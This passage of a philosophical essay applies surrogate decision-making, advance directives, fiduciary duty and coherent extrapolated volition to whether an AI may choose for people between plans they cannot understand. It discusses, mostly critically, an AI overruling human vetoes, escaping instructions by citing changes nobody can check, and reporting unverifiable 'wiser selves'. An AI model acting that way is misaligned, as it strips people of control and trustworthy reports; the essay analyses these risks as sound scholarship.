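This argument avoids Estlund's fallacy by supplying the missing principle, that the quality of decisions determines who should make them. Readers who accept that principle will find much of the rest persuasive. The cancer example supports the principle less than it seems to, because each patient still decides whether to take the drug. Bentham's Bulldog also compares a human veto over a wiser AI to a beginner's veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, but in chess everyone agrees on what counts as winning. Bentham's Bulldog answers that AIs could also become better at working out the right goals, but people would then have to trust them about the goals as well as about how to reach them.

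In any case, this is an argument for AI rulers, not AI surrogates. Bentham's Bulldog expects humans to oppose many of the most important decisions, for example those made on behalf of wild animals or digital minds. If the daughter had the ventilator switched off so that the hospital could spend the money on a thousand strangers, the result might be excellent, but she would be deciding as her mother's surrogate only if her mother would have wanted that.

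### Fiduciaries and their clients

Fiduciary theory derives duties from power that someone already has. A fiduciary, such as a trustee, has discretionary power over another person's interests and owes that person loyalty and care. Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, applies the idea to AI assistants that people use for weeks or months. Developers have discretionary control over interests central to their users' welfare, such as their mental health and their ability to make decisions. Users come to rely on how developers use that control and cannot protect themselves against it.

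On Lange's account, fiduciary duties arise when someone commits, even tacitly, to serving another person's interests and that person reasonably depends on the commitment. Control is not enough, since employers control their employees without thereby becoming their fiduciaries. He thinks developers make this commitment by designing assistants that seem attentive and concerned for the user. Terms of service that deny the commitment would not normally cancel it.

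Lange places the duties on the developer because the developer controls the system's training, memory and updates. If several companies share that control, they share the duties. Besides loyalty, which limits how far developers may serve themselves, he lists care, good faith and candour. Developers must look for harms that users cannot see, such as delusions that build up over weeks of conversation. They may revise a system only for purposes consistent with the relationship that users have invested in, and they must tell users about important changes.

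A competent person's fiduciary differs from a surrogate because the client can still give instructions, reject advice or hire someone else. A patient who appoints a surrogate starts out in the same position as that client. In Utah, signing the appointment document does not affect her right to make her own health care decisions while she has capacity.

The duty of candour also requires more when the people affected can be informed, as the woman in the coma cannot. A developer could not explain plan B's new goods to the population, but it could tell people what it stood to earn from the plan, how often its AI had been wrong about things they could check, and what it had changed in the system since they last agreed to use it.

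But a developer could fulfil all these duties and still have no right to choose between plans A and B. Lange's duties govern the use of power and don't establish who should have it. They are also duties that a developer owes to individual users. He leaves conflicts between users for later work, and some of the people the plans affect may never have used the AI.

The legal theorist Evan Fox-Decent goes further and, as Rost explains, bases the state's authority on a fiduciary relationship. The governed need not have chosen their fiduciary, but it must act in their interest and the arrangement must remain revocable. This is probably the most promising basis for the authority of an AI that nobody appointed. People who could not understand plan B might well keep the power to dismiss the AI, but they would have to use that power without knowing whether the AI had served them well.

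## Advance directives and instructions fixed before the event

A patient can limit a surrogate's discretion in advance by leaving written instructions. If the woman in the coma had clearly refused long-term ventilation in writing, her daughter would have had very little to decide. People who expect an AI to face decisions beyond their comprehension could likewise write their instructions now. Patients' experience with such documents is discouraging, though some parts of a directive work much better than others.

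### How a directive takes effect

Giving an instruction is less formal than appointing a surrogate. Under the Hawaii State Legislature's bill, a patient can give an instruction just by telling her doctor, who must then record it in her medical record. To appoint a surrogate, she must sign a document in front of an adult witness, who must reasonably believe that she is acting freely and knows what she is doing. The witness cannot be the surrogate, the surrogate's partner, a relative of the patient or anyone who stands to inherit from her.

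Doctors may not need an advance directive until years after the patient wrote it. They then have to decide whether it is valid and whether it applies, which England's Mental Capacity Act treats as separate questions. A refusal of treatment is no longer valid if the patient withdrew it while she had capacity, later gave someone else power over the same decision, or acted in a way clearly inconsistent with it. A valid refusal applies only if she described the treatment and circumstances the doctors now face. Even then, it does not apply if there are reasonable grounds to believe that circumstances have arisen which she did not anticipate and which would have affected her decision. Suppose a woman's directive refused ventilation in the event of a major stroke, and by the time she had one ten years later, a new drug woke most such patients. Her doctors could reasonably doubt that the refusal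 covered her case.

If the refusal is valid and applies, it has the same force as one she gives today. When it concerns life-sustaining treatment, the Act also requires a signed and witnessed document stating that the refusal stands even if her life is at risk.

A patient can change her mind while she has capacity. Under the Hawaii bill, a later instruction replaces an earlier one where they conflict, but it revokes a formal directive only if she expressly intends it to and has capacity at the time.

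### Refusals, demands and Ulysses clauses

The English Act gives this binding force only to refusals, so a patient can forbid an operation in advance but cannot oblige a surgeon to perform one. Wijsbek and Nys (2022) argue in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* that treating someone against her will always violates her autonomy, but declining to do what she asks does not, because a right to have it done would place a duty on somebody else to do it. Refusals are also more practical. Doctors can respect any number of them at once by leaving the patient alone, whereas demands can conflict or be impossible to meet.

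An ordinary directive gives way when its author changes her mind. A Ulysses clause is meant to hold. The name comes from Homer's hero, who had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens safely, and told them to ignore him if he begged to be released. A woman with bipolar disorder might know that she rejects her medication whenever she becomes manic, and regrets it afterwards. The Hawaii bill would let her name that kind of episode in a directive about mental health care and give up her power to revoke the directive while it lasts. She would need two witnesses, physically present, to attest that she understood the consequences and was under no pressure. (For an ordinary appointment, one witness on a video call is enough.)

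Under the bill, any patient with capacity also keeps the right to decide about her own care, so the clause probably matters most when the episode has made her capacity doubtful. The clause is workable because other people can recognise the episode, and because she normally recovers and can then cancel it if she thinks it was a mistake.

### Why written instructions fail

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004) make the best-known attack on living wills, or written treatment instructions, in *Enough*. They accept for the sake of argument that earlier choices should govern, and ask what it would take for a living will to carry them out. People must have a living will, decide what treatment they would want, and state it clearly. The document must then reach whoever is deciding, who must understand and follow it. Fagerlin and Schneider conclude that American practice met none of these conditions and largely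 could not.

When they wrote, about 18% of Americans had a living will, as did 35% of a group of dialysis patients who all thought living wills were a good idea. Some people put off signing, but many preferred to leave decisions to others. In two large hospital studies, between 70 and 80% of patients wanted their family and doctor to make the final decision about resuscitation rather than have their own stated preferences followed.

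Those who do write instructions are often unsure what they want. In one experiment, researchers described the same treatment to 201 elderly people in different words. When the description was negative, 12% chose the treatment, compared with 18% when the wording came from a directive already in use and 30% when the description was positive. About three quarters changed their minds at least once.

Several generations of reformers have failed to draft adequate advance directives. Early living wills were too general to settle anything, so reformers wrote detailed questionnaires, but these asked about more situations than patients could understand. Next came the "values history", in which a patient sets out her broad beliefs and others infer her answers from them. Fagerlin and Schneider think such documents mostly elicit platitudes. Clayton, Supiano and colleagues (2024) point out in *Advance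 Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* that the standard legal forms miss many of the situations that arise in dementia.

A living will also has to be available when it is needed. Researchers who checked the hospital charts of 182 patients with living wills found the form in only 16% of the charts. Even when the form is available, it may change little. Doctors and families don't think it applies until they conclude that the patient is dying, and they seldom conclude that until she is so ill that further treatment looks pointless anyway. Fagerlin and Schneider knew of only one trial that tested whether reading a directive made relatives better at predicting the patient's choices, and in that trial it did not.

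They object to the policy of urging everybody to sign a living will. They would still consider one for a patient whose crisis is close, whose medical situation is plain and whose wishes are specific and strong. That exception is important for AI because it describes a person who can already see the decision coming.

### Whether preferences last, and how strictly people mean them

An instruction written years ahead is a poor guide if its author would no longer give it. Fagerlin and Schneider cite a pooled analysis of eleven studies in which 71% of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same, over periods as short as two years. More recent evidence is less reassuring. Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reviewed 25 studies covering 5,711 patients. In ten of them, more than half the patients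 changed their goals or preferences at least once. This is partly because the reviewers counted any change at any time and used the highest figure a study gave, and studies that questioned patients more often found more change. But even one change matters if the patient makes it after signing the directive and before losing capacity.

The strongest contrary evidence comes from the Netherlands. *Stability of end-of-life preferences in relation to health status and life-events* (van Wijmen, Pasman and colleagues, 2018) followed more than 5,000 people with directives for six years. Of those who had recently been through an illness, a bereavement or another major event, about 97% reported that their preferences were unchanged or stronger. The participants belonged to a right-to-die society or a Christian patients' association, so most had probably thought harder about death than the average patient.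 The study also relied on their own reports of whether their views had changed, rather than comparing their answers to the same medical question at different times, and people are bad at noticing that they have changed their minds. The two results are compatible, because committed people keep their general outlook while sick people's choices about particular treatments change with their health, mood and understanding of the prognosis.

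Some patients seem to expect this and don't want their words taken literally. For *How Strictly Do Dialysis Patients Want Their Advance Directives Followed?* (1992), Sehgal and colleagues asked 150 patients whether they would want dialysis continued or stopped if they developed advanced Alzheimer's disease, and then how much leeway their doctor and surrogate should have to override that answer if overriding it would be best for them. Of these patients, 39% gave no leeway, 31% gave complete leeway, and the rest fell in between. Two patients could therefore sign identical forms, one meaning it as an order and the other as a suggestion. Adding a question about leeway to the form would be an easy way to tell which they meant.

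### The contented patient

Even a clear and settled directive raises the question of why an earlier choice should govern someone who now wants something else. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, concludes that autonomy protects the ability to shape a whole life by one's own values. A more common explanation for respecting people's choices is that they know their own interests best, but people are also free to smoke when they themselves think it is bad for them, and to refuse a treatment so that someone else can have it. That explanation alone would also give directives little force, because nobody is an expert on a condition she has never been in. On Dworkin's account, a person who decides how she will live with dementia is exercising the ability that autonomy protects, and a patient with serious dementia has lost that ability.

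Dworkin tests this on a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document refusing blood even if he later begs for it. If the man is lucid when he begs for blood after an accident, Dworkin would give it to him, since he has made a new decision. If the accident has temporarily deranged him, and he would be appalled on recovering to have received blood, Dworkin would withhold it. The answers differ because only the lucid man is able to revise his earlier decision. His present desire cannot explain the difference, since he wants the blood in both cases. Later regret cannot explain it either, because Dworkin would give the lucid man blood even if he were certain to regret it the next day.

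The example is persuasive for a man who will recover, but less so for dementia, where the patient will not regain the capacity to object. Dworkin later supplied another argument, which Wijsbek and Nys summarise. He distinguished people's experiential interests, in having pleasant experiences and avoiding bad ones, from their critical interests, in living by the values that give their lives meaning. He put critical interests first whenever the two conflict. He applied this to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student remembered as "undeniably one of the happiest people" he had known. If Margo had earlier asked to die in that state, Dworkin's view supports following her directive.

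Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replies that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy her life and take part in it. Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, instead denies the premise that patients like Margo can no longer form critical interests, and doubts that they have lost the capacity for autonomy. A woman who cannot plan her week may still believe that helping others is worthwhile, and feel that she has failed when she doesn't help. If so, the directive conflicts with a critical interest she has now, not only with her enjoyment of life.

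Wijsbek and Nys answer that someone with severe dementia has lost the ability to revise her values, which is different from revising them. They borrow the philosopher Govert den Hartogh's contrast between dementia and the conversion of Saul, who gave up his old values when he became Paul. Jaworska's reply seems right for the stage of the disease when patients can still care about something as worthwhile, and den Hartogh's for the stage when they no longer can, so doctors have to judge which stage a patient has reached.

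### The Dutch case of 2016

The Netherlands allows a doctor to end the life of a patient who has lost capacity, based on the patient's earlier written request. In 2016 the geriatrician Marinou Arends did so for a 74-year-old woman whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs. Cornel. Mrs. Cornel had watched her mother spend twelve years in a nursing home with dementia. After her own diagnosis in 2012, she requested that euthanasia be carried out when she could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she changed the timing to "when I deem the time is right", though she still insisted that she never wanted to enter an institution. She probably made the change because the Dutch medical association then required patients to confirm the request in person, as a doctor had told her.

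In the nursing home, Mrs. Cornel roamed the corridors looking for her husband and cried a great deal. She told staff about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. But Arends asked three times whether to help her die, and she never agreed. Once she answered that this would be going too far. Arends, two independent doctors, the care team and the family all concluded that she was suffering unbearably and that her directive applied. Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her what was going to happen. When Mrs. Cornel half rose during the injections, her family held her down.

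*First prosecution of a Dutch doctor since the Euthanasia Act of 2002* (Asscher and van de Vathorst, 2019) describes how three bodies read Mrs. Cornel's written directive. The review committee thought she might have meant euthanasia either on admission or at a time she would choose beforehand, and held that this doubt called for caution. A disciplinary court also found the directive ambiguous, did not allow any interpretation of it, and gave the doctor, Arends, a warning. The criminal court acquitted Arends and found the request clear when read alongside Mrs. Cornel's conversations with her doctors, her husband and her daughter.

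The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal. The written request must specifically ask for death in the event of advanced dementia, but doctors may interpret it using other evidence of what the patient intended. They may not act on it if her current behaviour shows that her condition differs from the one she described. She must also be suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement.

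That last requirement means the ruling did not settle Margo's case. Mrs. Cornel's directive and her present suffering both supported euthanasia, and Dutch doctors may not end the life of a contented patient, whatever she once wrote. Asscher and van de Vathorst think doctors morally should follow such a patient's directive. Many Dutch doctors disagree, and 220 of them placed newspaper advertisements stating that they would never perform euthanasia on someone unaware of it. No doctor is obliged to follow a euthanasia directive, because it is a request rather than a refusal of treatment.

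Doctors were already cautious before the ruling. Coers, Ronde and colleagues (2026), in *Euthanasia in advanced dementia*, interviewed people involved in 14 cases that doctors had handled by the spring of 2019. Doctors performed euthanasia in seven, and only two of those seven patients had entirely lost capacity. The doctors looked for agreement between the advance directive, what the patient now expressed and suffering they could see for themselves. One wife described her husband's falls, incontinence and nights of shouting as suffering "you wouldn't wish on a dog". The doctor had refused the request for euthanasia, and she recalled the remark that her husband still danced.

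### Documents written for AI

AI developers also write instructions for situations that have not happened yet. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, ranks instructions by source. OpenAI's firmest rules come first, followed by instructions from businesses that build on its models, then those from users. A later instruction normally replaces an earlier one from the same source, much as in the Hawaii bill, and OpenAI asks its models to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, relies mainly on values and judgement because the company expects rules to fail in cases nobody foresaw. Where the text is unclear, Claude should look for the reading that makes the document most coherent, based on its wording, Anthropic's stated reasons and the company's broader intentions. The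 Dutch criminal court read Mrs. Cornel's directive in a similar way.

Anthropic adds a few absolute prohibitions, for example on helping to create weapons capable of mass casualties. These resemble a patient's refusals, since they limit Claude's own actions and don't require it to bring anything about, so it can obey all of them at once by declining to act. They also resemble a Ulysses clause, because Claude is supposed to keep to them even when it can't immediately answer an argument for breaking them.

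Neither document is an advance directive in the most important sense, because the people it affects did not write it. Mrs. Cornel's request had authority because it concerned her own life. A developer writes about how its product will treat other people, which is closer to a hospital's rules for its staff. The population facing plans A and B would not have refused or authorised anything through such a document, and the developer can revise it without asking them.

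If the people themselves wrote the instructions, two of Fagerlin and Schneider's conditions would become easy to meet. A population needs only one document, and developers can train the AI on it, so nobody has to search the files for it. The other three conditions would become harder to meet. Wijsbek and Nys defend Mrs. Cornel's foresight by pointing out that people can learn about dementia from parents, patients and novels, and she could draw on her mother's twelve years with dementia. People writing instructions for plan B would have no relative who had lived under it. They also could not write about goods for which they have no concepts, so they would have to fall back on something like a values history. An AI told to protect human dignity in plan B would have to work out for itself what that required, and so would regain most of the discretion that the instruction was meant to remove.

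The most serious difficulty is deciding whether an instruction still applies. Under the English test, an advance refusal doesn't apply in circumstances that the person didn't anticipate and that would have affected her decision. People could not have anticipated what plan B involves, so almost any detailed instruction they left about it would be open to that challenge. If the AI may apply the test, it can release itself from an instruction by reporting a change that no one else can understand. If it may not, people are bound by instructions that may no longer fit their circumstances. Three Dutch bodies disagreed about one page of instructions, even though all of them understood nursing homes, dementia and death.

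### What people could still settle in advance

Fagerlin and Schneider recommend that patients appoint a surrogate instead of writing treatment instructions in advance. Appointing one involves only a few familiar choices, and the surrogate will know more when the time comes than the patient can know beforehand. The same reasoning suggests that people who cannot say what an AI should choose could still specify in advance who decides, by what procedure, and what is forbidden.

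Naming who decides is the least demanding of these, because people can judge a candidate by its record on matters they do understand. If a choice binds everyone, naming who decides would have to be a political decision.

Procedures also work fairly well in unfamiliar circumstances. People can tell whether a vote took place, whether a year has passed, or whether a trial stayed within one consenting town, without understanding what is being offered. They could also say how strictly they want their instructions followed, as the dialysis patients did, although a population divided between "no leeway" and "complete leeway" would have to settle on one answer. However, people can follow a procedure perfectly and still approve something terrible.

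How well a prohibition works depends heavily on its wording. People can usually observe whether an AI has broken the rule "Do not alter anyone's body without that person's agreement," but "Do not destroy what makes life worth living" leaves the AI to decide whether plan B does so. Even a clear prohibition is risky, because people cannot see what harm the alternatives to plan B would bring, and the forbidden act might one day be the only way to prevent a disaster. Letting the AI make an exception in that case would bring back the problem of applicability, because the AI would be deciding when the prohibition applies. People who want a prohibition to hold would have to accept that it will occasionally give the wrong result.

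They could not bind themselves to the prohibition as a Ulysses clause would. The woman with bipolar disorder binds herself for an episode in which her judgement fails. A population that changes its mind about plan B still has its general capacity to run its own affairs, and on Dworkin's reasoning a new decision made with that capacity replaces the old one. This reasoning runs into a problem if the AI talked them into the change. In advance, they could at most slow themselves down, for example by requiring two votes several years apart before anyone lifts the prohibition, as many countries do for constitutional amendments.

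They would have good reason to guard against one change of mind. Suppose the AI carried out plan B despite a prohibition, and the plan changed people's values so that they were glad of it afterwards. They would be more like Paul than Margo, because they would be fully capable people with new values, entitled to decide what happened next. But their approval wouldn't show that the AI had been entitled to act, because the plan itself would have produced that approval. A rule against changing people's values without their prior agreement would therefore have to be enforced before the change, since afterwards there might be nobody who wanted to enforce it.

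## Substituted judgment, or what the person would choose if able to understand

When a patient's instructions don't cover a decision, her surrogate turns to substituted judgment. An AI deciding between plans A and B could likewise try to work out what people would choose if they understood plan B's unfamiliar goods, and then carry out that choice. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide the standard into a counterfactual question about what the patient would have decided in her present circumstances if she had capacity, and a normative claim that her surrogate ought to act on the answer. In hospitals, people worry mostly about the question, because relatives often get the answer wrong. With plan B, it is doubtful that the question has a single answer or that the answer would have much authority.

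### What the surrogate should imagine

Asking what a woman in a coma would choose if she had capacity is slightly absurd if taken literally, because with capacity she wouldn't be in a coma or need a ventilator. The philosopher Edward Wierenga raised a puzzle of this kind in 1983. *A Mixed Judgment Standard for Surrogate Decision Making* describes Deborah Barnbaum's solution, which is to imagine the patient awake and deciding what should happen to her in her actual medical condition.

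Broström, Johansson and Nielsen (2007) point out in *What the patient would have decided* that the standard formula doesn't specify how much capacity the imagined patient has, or what else to assume about her outlook and circumstances. The daughter could picture her mother on the last day she had capacity, but many patients decline slowly and are already deciding badly by then. She could picture her mother at her most capable, perhaps thirty years earlier and with different priorities. She could ask what her mother would characteristically have decided, but that may not help either. Broström and colleagues describe a man, mildly depressed for most of his life, who would characteristically have put off deciding. Or she could imagine an ideal version of her mother, calm and fully informed, who never existed.

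*A Mixed Judgment Standard* gives a case in which the decision depends on which version of the patient the surrogate considers. Phil, a retired philosopher, cared above all about his family and the life of the mind. Late in life he developed anxiety and avoided even minor decisions. After a stroke he is permanently unconscious on a respirator. The younger Phil would probably have had it switched off, while the anxious Phil would have found that decision too daunting and left it running. The paper proposes that Phil's daughter ask what she herself would decide if she held his values, instead of reconstructing how he made decisions. On that basis, she has the respirator removed.

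This works for Phil because his daughter knows what family and inquiry are, so she can see how his values apply to the use of a respirator. An AI could use people's values in the same way. But those values have never had anything to do with plan B's new goods, so the AI would have to connect the two through its own reasoning, and making that connection is most of the decision.

The AI also cannot look to an earlier time when people understood plan B, because they never did. Of the versions of a person that Broström and colleagues consider, only an idealised one could make this choice, and the AI would have to give that version new concepts as well as new facts. It is hard to do that without changing the person's values, because someone who learns what friendship is usually also comes to care about having friends.

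### Joseph Saikewicz

In 1976 doctors found that Joseph Saikewicz, a 67-year-old man with a profound intellectual disability, had an incurable leukaemia. He had lived in state institutions in Massachusetts since 1923, could not speak, and had never been able to make medical decisions. Chemotherapy would make him ill and offered a 30 to 40% chance of remission, which would probably last between two and thirteen months. Because he couldn't cooperate, staff would probably have to restrain him during infusions, for at least twelve hours a day and up to five days. Without treatment he would probably die within weeks or months, fairly painlessly. A judge ordered that he should not have chemotherapy, and the state's highest court approved the order in July, before he died in September.

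In *Superintendent of Belchertown State School v. Saikewicz*, the trial judge had found that most people with Saikewicz's disease who are able to choose accept chemotherapy. The New Jersey court in *Quinlan* had given some weight to what most people would want, but Justice Liacos (1977) explained why most patients' choices were much weaker evidence in Saikewicz's case. Anyone with Karen Quinlan's injuries would be as unaware as she was, so other people's wishes about that condition were reasonable evidence. But patients who accept chemotherapy know why they are suffering and what they hope to gain, whereas Saikewicz would have known only the suffering. A fair comparison would be with what most people would choose if they knew only that they were about to undergo something entirely new to them, that it would hurt, and that they could not understand its advantages.

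The court asked what Saikewicz would decide if he had capacity, while "taking into account the present and future incompetency of the individual". This meant imagining a Saikewicz who understood leukaemia and chemotherapy but was deciding on behalf of a man who would never understand them.

Saikewicz had never formed a view on anything like this, so the court based its decision on his likely pain, fear and confusion. A judge applying the best-interests standard would have considered the same things. Liacos admitted that the court had to rely more on objective criteria than it would for someone like Quinlan. He still described the decision as Saikewicz's choice, for the sake of equality. People with capacity may refuse such treatment, and he thought it would demean Saikewicz to make him undergo what they could decline. That is a good reason to let someone refuse on his behalf, even though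 the refusal would not be his own choice.

The court also rejected the New Jersey approach of leaving such decisions to families, doctors and an ethics committee. It wanted a judge to decide after hearing every reasonable argument for treatment. According to the Committee for Public Counsel Services' *Substituted Judgment and Extraordinary Treatment* (2014), Massachusetts judges were still applying the *Saikewicz* test almost forty years later, and they did so after a full hearing at which the patient had a right to a lawyer.

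### Formerly capable, never capable, or not yet capable

A patient who once had capacity usually leaves some evidence of what she valued. In *Matter of Spring*, another Massachusetts case, a man on dialysis had never said what he would want, but his wife and son believed he would ask to stop. Phillips and Wendler restrict their account of substituted judgment to patients who once had capacity, because only they had the chance to form their own values while they had it.

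The people facing plans A and B are in a better position than these patients on most subjects, because they have settled views about family, work, freedom and risk, and the AI can ask them. But they are more like Saikewicz when it comes to the goods that only plan B offers. They have never understood these goods, and no friend can recall a remark about them. People's known values therefore give the least guidance about these goods, which are the main reason for preferring plan B.

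Children are a third comparison, since they may come to understand the decision later. Wilkinson and colleagues discuss Hannah, who at 12 refused a heart transplant although doctors thought she would die within months without one. She later changed her mind, and at 18 she said she was glad she had. Software might one day predict such changes. Wilkinson and colleagues conclude that these predictions could help in judging what is best for a child, but cannot be the basis for substituted judgment as they might be for an adult, where the point is to respect the autonomy the patient used to have. An AI could not base substituted judgment on people's future gratitude for plan B either, even leaving aside that the plan itself would have produced the gratitude.

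### How understanding can reverse the answer

Some invented numbers show how much depends on the version of a person that the AI imagines. Suppose each plan gets one score out of ten for a familiar good, such as family life, and another for a good that people have no concept of. Plan A scores 8 on the familiar good and 2 on the unfamiliar one. Plan B scores 5 and 6. Let w be the weight on the familiar good, between 0 and 1, which leaves 1 − w for the unfamiliar one. The totals are:

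Plan A: 8w + 2(1 − w) = 2 + 6w

Plan B: 5w + 6(1 − w) = 6 − w

Plan A scores higher only if w, the weight on the familiar good, is more than 4/7, or about 0.57. If people as they are now would give the familiar good a weight of 0.7, Plan A scores higher, by 6.2 to 5.3. But if understanding the unfamiliar good would move that weight to 0.5, Plan B would score higher, by 5.5 to 5.

The question of what these people would choose if they understood the plans has two answers. They choose plan A if the AI corrects their factual beliefs but keeps their weights fixed, and plan B if it also lets their weights change as they learn. More data wouldn't settle the matter, because the AI in this example already knows every score and weight exactly.

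The AI could also imagine teaching people only enough to bring w down to 0.6. Plan A would still win, by 5.6 to 5.4, but a little more teaching would put plan B ahead. So whoever decides how much the imagined people learn can, without lying, decide which plan wins.

Even the starting weight of 0.7 is partly invented, because people cannot weigh a good they have no concept of. It can only represent something like their general attachment to what they know.

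Under the *Saikewicz* test, it also matters that people might have to live under plan B without ever understanding it. A vaccine protects someone who has never heard of viruses, but a novel does nothing for someone without language. If lack of understanding reduced plan B's score on the unfamiliar good from 6 to 4 and left plan A's scores unchanged, plan A would win by 5 to 4.5, even at the fully informed weight of 0.5. An AI that followed the Massachusetts court would have to work out which of plan B's benefits reach people who cannot understand them.

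### Whether a hypothetical choice has authority

Even if the AI could settle on one version of the counterfactual, it would still need a reason to act on a choice that nobody has made. *The Substituted Judgment Standard*, Broström's doctoral thesis (2007), reviews the usual reasons for respecting people's decisions. Making decisions develops the ability to make them, people like being in control, they are generally the best judges of their own interests, and choosing freely may be valuable in itself. Broström argues that these reasons don't automatically extend to hypothetical choices. The woman in the coma gets no practice at deciding, and no feeling of control, when her daughter correctly guesses what she would have said.

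Broström suggests that the value of substituted judgment lies in the surrogate's attitude. The daughter shows respect for her mother by trying to see the decision from her perspective, and on this view an honest mistake does no moral harm in itself. He finds this more convincing for patients in a vegetative state than for those who will regain capacity. It is even less convincing for people who are awake and will have to live with the AI's mistake.

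Phillips and Wendler defend the standard differently. They agree that if an unconscious patient left no instructions, nobody can respect her liberty to decide. But they argue that autonomy also includes forming a view of how one's life should go and having it go that way, and a surrogate can still help her life go the way she wanted. On their "endorsed life" approach, the surrogate picks the option that best promotes the life the patient valued. Predicting what she would have chosen is a rule of thumb that sometimes works badly for finding that option.

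Their example is an unconscious patient who needs intravenous antibiotics and who always refused needles. If she refused them because of a religious belief about the body, her surrogate has a strong reason to refuse too. If she had a phobia that she regretted and thought baseless, the surrogate should accept the antibiotics, even though she would have said no. Sometimes several treatments fit the patient's values equally well, and then there is no single correct answer.

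Applied to plans A and B, this approach favours the weight of 0.7 over 0.5, because nobody has yet endorsed a life in which the unfamiliar good matters that much. But many people value curiosity and regret their own timidity, so the AI might argue that their reluctance about plan B is like the needle phobia, an obstacle to the life they want. Phillips and Wendler's patient had made clear that she regretted her fear. An AI should need equally direct evidence before it treats people's caution as a fault, and since these people are awake, it can ask them. A daughter acting as surrogate may be relieved when several options fit the patient's values and there is no single right answer. An AI in the same situation would be free to choose how everyone lives, but the people can make that choice themselves.

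The philosopher Daniel Brudney bases substituted judgment on authenticity, which means continuing the life the patient actually led. Phillips and Wendler object that people don't entirely approve of the lives they lead. They imagine a man who loved his family but became angry under stress, made medical decisions without regard to them, and apologised afterwards. A surrogate who continued his life as he lived it would disregard his family again.

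Brudney's later work seems to meet this objection. Moore, Blumenthal-Barby and Nelson (2025), in *Substituted Judgment and Uncomfortable Truths*, explain that he now assesses a patient's values by how stable they were over time, how well they fitted together, how far the patient affirmed them on reflection, and how committed the patient was to them. He compares a devout, lifelong Jehovah's Witness with a recent, not very devout convert who has belonged to several faiths. Both would refuse a blood transfusion. That nearly settles the matter for the lifelong believer, but for the convert it may count for fairly little, and other considerations, such as his welfare, can outweigh it.

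This is probably the most useful repair for decisions that people cannot understand, because it treats the authority of a hypothetical choice as a matter of degree. A predicted preference for plan B's new goods scores low on all of Brudney's measures, since nobody has held it for even a day, reflected on it or given anything up for it. Even if the AI were certain that people would choose plan B once they understood it, that hypothetical choice would give the AI little authority to impose the plan.

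### Coherent extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed something close to substituted judgment for all of humanity. A superintelligent AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

Yudkowsky introduces the idea through Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it. It is in box B, so giving him box A doesn't really help him. Correcting that one mistake is enough to see what he would prefer. Yudkowsky then makes Fred a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code he would want an AI to have. To decide, Fred would need years of education and would have to answer moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask. Different courses of learning would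 lead him to different answers. In terms of the scoring example, telling Fred where the diamond is only corrects a score, but educating the hunter-gatherer may change his weights.

Yudkowsky uses three measures to describe how far such an extrapolation can go wrong. "Spread" is how unpredictable the result is, "muddle" is how far the person's wishes contradict each other, and "distance" is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. A preference for plan B would be at the greatest distance, because the person as he is now could not understand it. It would also have spread if some ways of learning about plan B led to a weight of 0.6 and others to 0.5.

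Yudkowsky thinks guidance from people's future selves should carry less weight the more distant those selves are, and that positive instructions should lose weight much faster than warnings. If people's distant future selves would probably place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons nobody today can understand, the AI shouldn't fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but it probably should stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. When people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down safely rather than guess.

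This is a sensible rule, and it would stop an AI from imposing plan B just because people would supposedly want it one day. It protects people less well if the warning is about plan A. The AI could report that people's wiser selves were horrified by how they live now, and nobody could tell whether that was true. Stopping would also leave people exposed to plan A's hidden risks.

Yudkowsky sets a stricter limit for human helpers. In his view, they shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily agree to, because people are poor at such predictions and too fond of interfering in each other's lives. He thinks AI calls for different precautions. An AI might lack both faults, but the people facing plan B couldn't confirm this, which is a reason to hold it to the human limit for positive actions.

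The proposal does address how to decide for people who disagree, which the law of surrogates does not. Yudkowsky would consider how strong and settled people's wishes are, so a clear, strong preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%. He also wants people's own wishes to determine how the AI extrapolates them. But this brings back the gap that Broström and colleagues found, because people as they are now might want the AI to keep their weights fixed, while the better-informed people they would become might not.

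### Whether a fully informed self could choose

Philosophers had already examined a similar idea in "full information" theories of well-being, which hold that something is good for a person if she would want it when fully informed. In Peter Railton's version, the informed self considers what she would want her actual, less informed self to want. The *Saikewicz* court similarly imagined a man who understood chemotherapy choosing for one who did not.

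David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) questions whether anyone could have the full information these accounts require. To compare possible lives, a person's fully informed ideal self has to know what each is like from the inside. But some experiences depend on ignorance. Life in a closed religious community, for example, feels different to someone who knows all the alternatives. The ideal self could try the lives one at a time, forgetting each before starting the next, but she would then have to recover all the memories and rank the lives from a single point of view. Sobel also worries that the ideal self might find ordinary life so limited that she would rather her actual self were dead, much as some people say they would rather die than live with severe brain damage.

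Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that personality affects what people can appreciate, so a self who could appreciate every possible life might have to be a very different person. It is then unclear why the actual person should care about that other person's advice. This is the more serious objection for plan B, because anyone with enough experience of its goods to judge them would have changed in the process. People could reasonably reply that the AI had consulted someone else.

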